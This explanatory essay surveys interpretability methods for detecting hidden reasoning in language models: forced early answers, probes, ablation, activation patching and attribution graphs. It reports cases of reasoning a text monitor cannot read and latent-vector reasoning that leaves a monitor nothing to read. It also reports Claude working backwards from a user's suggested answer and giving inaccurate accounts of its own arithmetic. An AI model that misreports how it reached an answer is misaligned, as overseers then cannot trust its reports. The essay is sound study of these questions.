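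The researcher can also change the 36 to 38. If the model now answers 33, its answer depends on the number in the text. If it still answers 31, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake and silently redone the multiplication. Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

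In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and made each model answer immediately. They also gave the unfinished reasoning to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it indicated an answer yet. On a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the eventual answer from the start, but Gemini could not identify the answer from the text until later. The researchers could also read the answer from the models' activations early on. They call such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as though it were still working out the answer.

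On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers were instead close to chance at first and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers compared how fast the forced answers and Gemini's readings became more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the model reached it. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the tests was smaller, with differences of 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond.

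This is good evidence that the models could have answered many of the easier questions without most of their reasoning, but weaker evidence that the reasoning had no effect. A forced answer shows what the model would output if stopped, not that it had settled on that answer. The remaining text could still be a check that would have changed the answer if it had turned up a mistake. A model that can get 31 without writing the second step may also still read the number from that step when it is there.

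### Asking a model not to reason

Experimenters can also vary the instruction about reasoning. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), Singh, Le and colleagues gave models the same questions with three kinds of prompt: one with an instruction to reason step by step, one with an instruction not to, and a neutral one with no instruction about reasoning. Their score combines evidence from the model's behaviour and its internal workings. It is positive when the model's response to the neutral prompt is more like its response when told to reason than its response when told not to.

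For Qwen3-4B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, the scores were between 1.79 and 2.38 on grade-school maths problems and on yes-or-no questions that need several steps. Singh and colleagues call this their cleanest detection of hidden reasoning. It suggests that the model handles a neutral prompt much as it handles a request to reason. But a positive score measures resemblance and doesn't identify any step, so the model could process the two prompts similarly in many respects and still reach the answer by a different procedure.

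The comparison also works only if the model follows the instruction not to reason. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 575 tokens of reasoning on average even when the prompt told it not to, compared with about 24 for the Instruct version. Its scores were also positive, between 0.33 and 0.60, but it never had a condition in which it answered without reasoning. Singh and colleagues therefore read its scores mainly as evidence that the model reasons in much the same way whatever the prompt. The smaller blinders on Clever Hans had the same defect, since they often failed to block his view.

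### From an influence to a mechanism

A hint can change an answer in several ways. When a prompt says that a professor favours C, the model might copy C. It might check C first and accept it if it seems plausible. Or it might solve the problem as usual and use the hint only to choose between two answers that seem equally good. Each of these could raise the share of answers that match the hint from 20 to 62 percent.

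More inputs can separate some of these possibilities. If the professor favours an obviously absurd answer, only a model that copies him, rather than checking his answer, will agree. If the hint works only as a tie-breaker, it should have little effect on questions that the model answers the same way every time without it. Pfungst worked in this way, testing first the effect of what the questioner knew, then of what the horse could see, and then of small head movements.

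But even a model that copies the hint could use more than one internal route. Attention might carry the letter C straight from the hint to the position where the model answers. Or the professor's authority might first change how the network represents the content of option C, so that C looks correct. If both routes give the same answers to every prompt we try, we can't find out which one the network uses by trying more prompts of the same kind. The signal from the hint to the answer passes through the activations, so we can't see it from outside the model, as Pfungst could see the signal pass from the questioner to the horse.

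## Probes that read information from activations

Researchers who can record a model's activations usually use a probe to look for information that the model computes but does not say. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, which makes it easy to overinterpret their results.

### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

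*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. If the activation is (1.5, 0.5), the weights are (2, −1) and *b* is −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Real activations are much longer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). For a property with many possible values, the probe computes one total for each value and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

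Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to recognise activations that contain enough information to answer a question. They did this as follows:

1. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks and saved activations for every token of the written reasoning.
2. They copied each activation into a separate run in which the model had been told to give only the answer. The label was 1 if the model then answered correctly and 0 if it didn't.
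3. They divided the questions into five groups, trained a probe on four of them and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Activations from the same piece of reasoning are very similar, so a probe tested on a question from its training set could score well just by recognising the question.
4. Training adjusted *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, −log(probability given to the correct label). In the example above, the penalty is 0.13 if the correct label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0. The language model itself doesn't change.

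Only 17 percent of Llama's activations had the label 1, so a useless probe that always answered 0 would be right 83 percent of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore measured AUROC, which is how often the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen activation labelled 1 than to one labelled 0. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. They also did better than chance in 587 of 600 pairings of a probe with a task it had not been trained on, so they hadn't just learned the quirks of one task.

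A probe that scores well on new questions can decode the property from the activations, at least for inputs like those in the test. If it scores badly, the activations may still contain the property in a form that this probe can't read. For example, a linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it couldn't reliably read a property that a model recorded by whether two numbers in the activation have the same sign.

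### When the probe does the work

A probe might succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task that gives each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo's activations can't contain these tags, so a probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag.

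They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3 percent could come mostly from memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the real task and the random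 tags.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of these methods, still recommends control tasks and takes high selectivity to show that the activations encode the property. But selectivity can mislead whether it is high or low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper explains that success on a control task may come partly from the activations, whereas selectivity is calculated as if it came entirely from the probe.

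High selectivity can mislead too, because a control task detects whether a probe memorises labels but not whether it calculates the answer itself. The imaginary probe that reads the factor 7 from the activations for 91 was trained on other numbers. If every number had a random label, those numbers' labels would not help a probe predict the label of 91, so every probe would fail the control task. A probe that did the factoring itself would therefore look highly selective. A better check is to train the same kind of probe on the other numbers' vectors before any layer has processed them, then test it on the unprocessed vector for 91. If that probe also gets 7, the first probe's result is no evidence that the network did any factoring.

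### Removing what a probe can read

Even if the activations contain the information, the model may not use it. In Merin's experiment with capital cities, for example, a probe could read the country at a position where that information had no effect on the answer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model used a property by removing it from the activations and checking if the model got worse at its task.

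A linear probe reads along a direction in the space of activations. If *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the researcher can replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*.

Then *u* · *h*′ = 0, so the probe gives the same output for every activation. Another probe may still detect the property along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the modified activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label.

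They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early model that predicts words from the text around them. Linear probes could identify broad parts of speech 92 percent of the time and the starts of phrases 85 percent of the time. Removing the information about parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing the information about phrase starts barely changed it, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. BERT's predictions seemed to depend on parts of speech but not on phrase starts, though both were easy to decode.

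Removing any information might reduce accuracy, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. For broad parts of speech, the random removal reduced accuracy only to 89.7 percent, which is strong evidence that the particular directions mattered. The evidence is weaker for the grammatical relations between words. Removing that information meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, which reduced accuracy to 7.1 percent, but removing 738 random directions reduced it almost as much, to 12.3 percent.

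The result for phrases also has limits. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which made the task unusually easy. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3 percent. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A linear method can also leave behind information that later layers could still use nonlinearly.

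### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were still writing their reasoning, which of four options the models would choose. They compared these predictions with answers the models were forced to give early and with Gemini's reading of the text. Those two methods suggested that much of the reasoning on easy questions was performative.

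Linear probes that read a single token's activation almost completely failed. On MMLU questions from outside the training set, the best one predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer 31.85 percent of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning, where guessing would score about 25 percent. An attention probe, which learns which earlier positions to give weight to and combines their activations, scored 87.98 percent. The answer was therefore readable early in the reasoning, but not from every token.

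The researchers also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24 percent, and they concluded that their real probes read the answer from the activations rather than working it out. This control is weaker evidence than it seems, because no probe, however powerful, could learn to answer new questions from random labels. The probes' small size supports the conclusion better, since a probe this small is very unlikely to store the history or law needed to answer the questions.

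Like the forced answers, the probes were well ahead of Gemini on MMLU but much less so on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. The table gives the difference between the rates at which the probe and Gemini became more accurate, and the results of an experiment in which the researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer:

| Model and test | Difference in rates | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the original |
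|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast is again clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Some of Gemini's lag may come from its instructions to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early.

Difficulty depends on both the question and the model. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had to do more of their reasoning on MMLU questions in writing. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the best probe averaged 55 percent accuracy, and its accuracy rose mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

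On an MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such a mismatch "performative" and say they don't mean deception by it.

Some signs of hesitation do seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. In these responses, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in about one step in 50, compared with about one in 22 in the rest. But these remarks did not reliably occur near the moments when the probe's prediction shifted, so they are a poor guide to when the model changes its answer.

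### Has the model already decided?

Even when a probe can read a model's answer early, the model may not have decided yet, because we can often predict a choice before anyone makes it. For example, someone might correctly predict that a friend will order soup before she has opened the menu. An answer that the model is forced to give early may also not be settled.

In another example from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted B, the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model noted the difference between the versions and switched to C, and the probe's prediction also changed to C. If the researchers had treated 90 percent confidence as a decision, they would have recorded an answer that the model later changed.

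*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment. A model is committed at a point in its reasoning only if it gives the correct answer when forced to answer there and at every later point tested. In the paper's experiments, probes could read information about the carries in a calculation both before and during the reasoning, but the model's forced answers usually became stable only near the end. Boppana and colleagues have part of this stronger evidence for the easy MMLU questions, where forced answers agreed with the probes from early on.

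A probe may also be reading the next word instead of the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles in which it had to choose between several named candidates. They trained two probes on the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. The first probe predicted the next name and was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent by chance. The second predicted the final answer and was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent by chance, even though all these responses ended in the correct answer.

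In the same puzzles, the final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Probes identified it correctly 18.2 percent of the time sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7 percent of the time one token before. A researcher who probed only one token before the answer might think the model had just decided, when the probe was detecting the upcoming word.

This explanation does not work well for *Reasoning Theater*, because the probes there often succeeded before the reasoning began, when the answer was not about to appear. Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in a setting much closer to that paper's. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions and an attention probe read all the preceding reasoning, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned. This experiment differed from their other one in model, task and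 type of probe, so they couldn't tell which difference reversed the result.

To show that an early state affects the answer, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, and the probes sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. So the early state can influence the choice, but at the low end of that range it rarely determined the outcome.

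*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe could predict GPT-OSS 20B's answer on a test about anachronisms well before the reasoning started. However, pushing the activations towards the other answer flipped hardly more answers than pushing them in an unrelated direction. The paper suggests that reasoning models rely more on the text they write and less on any early leaning.

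A failed push is not conclusive, though, because the direction may be wrong. Mehrafarin and Konstas warn that a probe's weights generally don't point along the difference between two classes, because some of them cancel noise. Suppose one number in the activation is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal perfectly, but when the signal changes, only the first number changes. Pushing along (1, −1) would also change the second number and could produce an activation that the model never normally has.

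### Models that reason in vectors

Some models feed internal vectors back in as input instead of writing out their reasoning, so a monitor such as Gemini would have no written reasoning to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two methods for training such models, Coconut and CODI. They applied each method to GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, both tiny by current standards. Each model produced six of these vectors, called latent tokens, before it answered.

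On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without any latent tokens. The researchers therefore looked for hidden steps only in school maths problems, where the latent tokens did affect accuracy. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

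Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the latent tokens with the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This method needs no training, so it can't learn the task itself. They kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector and worked backwards from the answer. They found all the steps of Carmen's problem, where 70 was among the top ten at the end, 30 and 40 appeared somewhere before it, and the numbers needed for each of those appeared earlier still or were in the question.

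Across the four models, this search found a complete expected solution in 65 to 93 percent of the correctly answered problems. With ten candidates for each vector, some matches could be accidental, so the researchers also searched for solutions taken from other problems. Even with five tries per problem, the search found these only 2 to 8 percent of the time. This makes it very unlikely that the search would find a solution in almost any set of vectors.

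The figures are this high only if numbers from the question count as found. When those numbers were excluded, the range for three of the four models fell to 8 to 17 percent, because these models' latent tokens mostly contained the results of steps rather than their inputs. The search also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of the problems the models got wrong, so the steps of a solution can be readable even when the model gives a different answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational.

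Finding the steps is much harder without an expected solution. Someone who already has the solution to Carmen's problem only has to check whether 30, 40 and 70 appear in the right order. Anyone starting from the latent tokens alone has to work out what produced each number. The 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from adding the 10 in the question to the 30 found earlier.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's method for open discovery tests such guesses by changing the question. When Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, the 40 should become 45 if it came from 5 × 8 and stay at 40 if it came from 30 + 10. They made three such changes for each proposed step. For GPT-2 Small trained with Coconut, they found a complete solution in 93 percent of correctly answered problems when they required one successful prediction per step, but in only 67 percent when they required all three. For Llama 3.2 1B trained the same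 way, the share was up to 49 points lower.

These checks show that a number in the latent tokens depends on the right numbers in the question, but not that the final answer depends on that number. The method also works only for problems whose numbers are all different and each fit into a single token, which left 460 problems. Both training methods used written solutions, so it isn't surprising that the latent tokens often contained the expected steps. A model that learned to reason in vectors without such examples might use steps that this method can't find.

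## Experiments that change the internal state

Researchers change a model's activations while it is running to test whether its answer depends on something a probe has detected. This is the usual test for claims about hidden steps, but it can mislead because the change may make the model work differently than it normally does.

### Copying a state from one run into another

The most common experiment is activation patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, illustrate it with short film reviews, after which a small model has to continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". The experiment goes as follows:

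1. Run the model on a favourable review, the base prompt.
2. Run it on an unfavourable version of the review, the source prompt, and save its activations.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then calculate from the altered state.
4. Compare the output with the output from step 1.

We can measure the effect by the model's score for "terrible" minus its score for "great". Suppose this difference is −3 for the base prompt and 5 for the source prompt, so switching the whole prompt raises it by 8. A patch that raises it from −3 to 1 has half the total effect.

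Copying the activations at every position of a layer always has the full effect, because the later layers compute only from those activations. It therefore can't show where the model represents the reviewer's opinion. Patching a single position is more informative. The two reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. At an early layer, patching either word alone had about half the effect of patching the whole layer, because the activations at the other word still came from the base prompt.

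### Removing and adding

Ablation removes a state, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from BERT's activations. If the output changes, it probably depended on something in the removed state. If it doesn't change, another part of the network may have compensated. The replacement value can also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study by Miller and colleagues, who found that scores based on ablation are very sensitive to seemingly insignificant design choices.

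Steering adds something to the activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *v* is a direction associated with some concept and *α* sets the strength. Steering can show that a direction is able to affect the output. But if *α* is large, the effect may be one that the model's own activations are never strong enough to produce. For example, Lindsey and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Haiku to give a synonym of "small" when the prompt asked for its opposite. They did so by replacing the internal features for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the change took effect only at about four times the features' usual strength.

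### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first working out *S* = *a* + *b* and then adding *c*. We run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 9, where *S* would be 9. If we're right, copying only *S* from the second run into the first should change the first run's output to 9 + 3 = 12.

The network wouldn't normally output 12 for either sum, since the correct answers are 6 and 18. If it does after the swap, we have good evidence that the state we copied plays the role of *S*. An output of 18 would suggest that we copied the whole answer. The prediction also distinguishes this algorithm from one that starts with *b* + *c*, because copying that sum would give 1 + 14 = 15.

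The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an algorithm correctly describes a network when the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching state in the network. As with the revisions that distinguish Evans's two speakers, we change one thing and check what else changes.

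To apply it, we need an alignment, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define as a set of network states for each variable and a function that translates those states into the variable's values. The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, but researchers have to discover it for a variable such as *S*. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of an activation to swap. The usual score is

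interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps that give the predicted output) / (all swaps).

A high score is evidence that the network calculates something equivalent to *S* and uses it, but not that it calculates *S* by any particular method.

### Attribution graphs

For most behaviours, nobody has an algorithm to test. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to suggest one. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feedforward networks. Its units, called features, often respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

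The transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of the original feedforward networks while using few features at a time. Replacing those networks with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which does not fully match the original. The best replacement for a smaller research model picked the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts.

The researchers therefore make a separate version for each prompt they study. They add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original model, and they copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. On that prompt, the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original.

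With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

contribution = (activity of the earlier feature) × (weight between the two).

If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, so we can trace the answer back through the features that led to it. The full graph of contributions can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least important ones and group related features by hand.

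The graph describes the replacement model. The researchers test whether it also describes Claude by changing the features' contributions to Claude's own activations.

### From Austin to Sacramento

The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows both the route through Texas and the direct shortcut to Austin. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features had the opposite effect on these two groups. The model therefore seems to identify the state and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

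They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence for a hidden step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a model with only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should not have answered Sacramento. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats the experiment as the best available standard for explanations of a model's internal states, because the test does not rely on the explanation. If the "Texas" features had stood for something else, replacing them with "California" should not have produced California's capital.

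The experiment doesn't show how much the Texas route normally contributes. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual activity, which does more than remove it. The "California" features may also have been strong enough to override the shortcut. Some swaps to places that are not American states needed an even stronger intervention.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

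Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude reworded the line so that it could end in "habit". They also replaced both words with "green" at various positions, but this changed the predicted last word only at the line break.

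In another test, the researchers activated Claude's internal representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word in 70 percent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without the intervention, Claude's next line was "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

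Pure improvisation is very unlikely for the "rabbit" couplet, because a state that existed before Claude wrote the line affected both its ending and the words leading up to it. The tests with "green" are weaker evidence about what Claude normally does, because they show only that it can write towards a word the researchers chose. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

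### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one route to the rough total and another to the last digit. The last-digit route relies on "lookup features", which respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues show why such a network needs an intermediate step. A feature becomes active when its total input is high enough, and the two numbers contribute to that input separately. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect a sum of exactly 5. The network has to respond to particular pairs of digits and then combine the results.

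The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the whole last-digit route but left the rough total mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two routes are largely separate.

Claude answered 98 with the 6 suppressed and 91 with the 9 suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

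The same lookup feature also works in text that isn't written as a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude therefore uses one component in calculations that are worded very differently, which is close to what Davies required for tacit knowledge of a rule.

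### What the false explanation proves

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude used that method in conversation and the two routes only when the prompt was a bare sum. They traced the answer in the same conversation in which they had asked for the explanation, and found the same features as for the bare sum.

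In the school method, the tens digit depends on the result of the ones column. In the network, the rough total survived when the researchers disrupted the last-digit route. This difference counts against defending Claude's explanation by equating the rough total with the carried 1, even though a total of about 92 leads to 95 rather than 85, as the carry would. The answer 98 doesn't help to decide whether the two are equivalent, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1.

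The case is the clearest available contrast between a procedure researchers inferred and one a model described. A single case shows that the two can differ, but not how often they do.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the graph shows that it did. But when a user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the answer was about 4, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. Claude can't calculate this cosine without a calculator, and the graph shows that it worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 made 0.8 less likely. Claude's accounts of its own working are therefore sometimes accurate, but a reader can't tell which ones from the text alone.

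### When the replacement model differs from the original

A replacement model can give the same output as the original by different means. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph's measure of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the underlying model. When they made the same changes to the activations in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. We should therefore trust a single link in a graph more than a long chain of links.

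Some differences between graphs come from the transcoder's design. On a prompt that links Copenhagen to Denmark, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges repeated features, so its graph doesn't show this.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can leave out the most important part of a computation. In one example, Claude was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features that mark B as the correct option, but did not show how Claude had recognised 1945 as the right year.

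Interventions reduce the problem because researchers measure the effects in the original model. In this example, Claude itself said "Sacramento". But Šekrst and Geld point out that some of the problem remains, because the "Texas" features still belong to the transcoder. The researchers also usually tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes success somewhat easier to achieve.

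### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch can also succeed by making a network do something it never normally does. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*,

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The output always equals *x*, and the signal passes only through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ contains the input but is not connected to the output. The unit *h*₂ is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is a dormant route.

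Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The three units hold (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. We patch along the direction that gives equal weight to *h*₁ and *h*₂. Since *h*₁ is 4 higher in the source run and *h*₂ is the same, the patch adds the average difference, 2, to both. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch worked only by switching on a unit that is never active otherwise, so it does not show where the network stores its input. If we instead copy the whole of *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source run, the units take the values (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

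Makelov and colleagues suggest testing for this illusion by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching along the rest. Here the rest is *h*₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had remained about as strong, that would have been evidence against an illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the patch raises the output by 4. Patching along the perpendicular direction gives (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output by 4, to −3, so the two effects cancel. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

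Distributed alignment search often finds parts of a model that affect the answer more than switching the entire prompt does. In a test on film reviews, a direction it found at a point just before the output changed one model's answer three times as much as switching the prompt did. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect even when it already exceeds the effect of switching the prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match that effect, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect is not by itself stronger evidence that researchers have found the right part.

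An unusually large effect doesn't prove that a finding is an illusion, because networks can contain parts that really oppose each other. Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature in Claude that makes "Austin" less likely when the model is about to write it. Their transcoder also avoids the bias that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, because it is trained to reproduce activations, not to change the answer.

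Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's criticism and disputed the claim about dormant routes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises their further argument that explanations from distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and control what a model does. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but the patch in the three-unit network also controls the output perfectly without showing how the unpatched network works.

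### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every patch is natural, more than one explanation may pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

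The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They tested two algorithms, and both passed the swapping test perfectly. The algorithms fitted the network in a total of 159 ways. The researchers also looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

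Some of these explanations describe the same procedure and differ only in which neurons carry it out, which may not matter to someone who wants to know the procedure. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they involve different hidden steps. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, and preferring the simplest one still left more than one candidate. There were fewer explanations when the researchers trained a network on up to four tasks at once. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the problem could be milder for them, but nobody can search a large model exhaustively to find out.

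Better tests can rule out some of the alternatives. If a network has two routes to an answer and either is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them reproduces the network's answers, whichever route it contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that in this case, comparing answers and also intervening on single components is enough to determine the right explanation. The Dallas prompt has this structure, so researchers needed interventions to show that Claude has the route through Texas.

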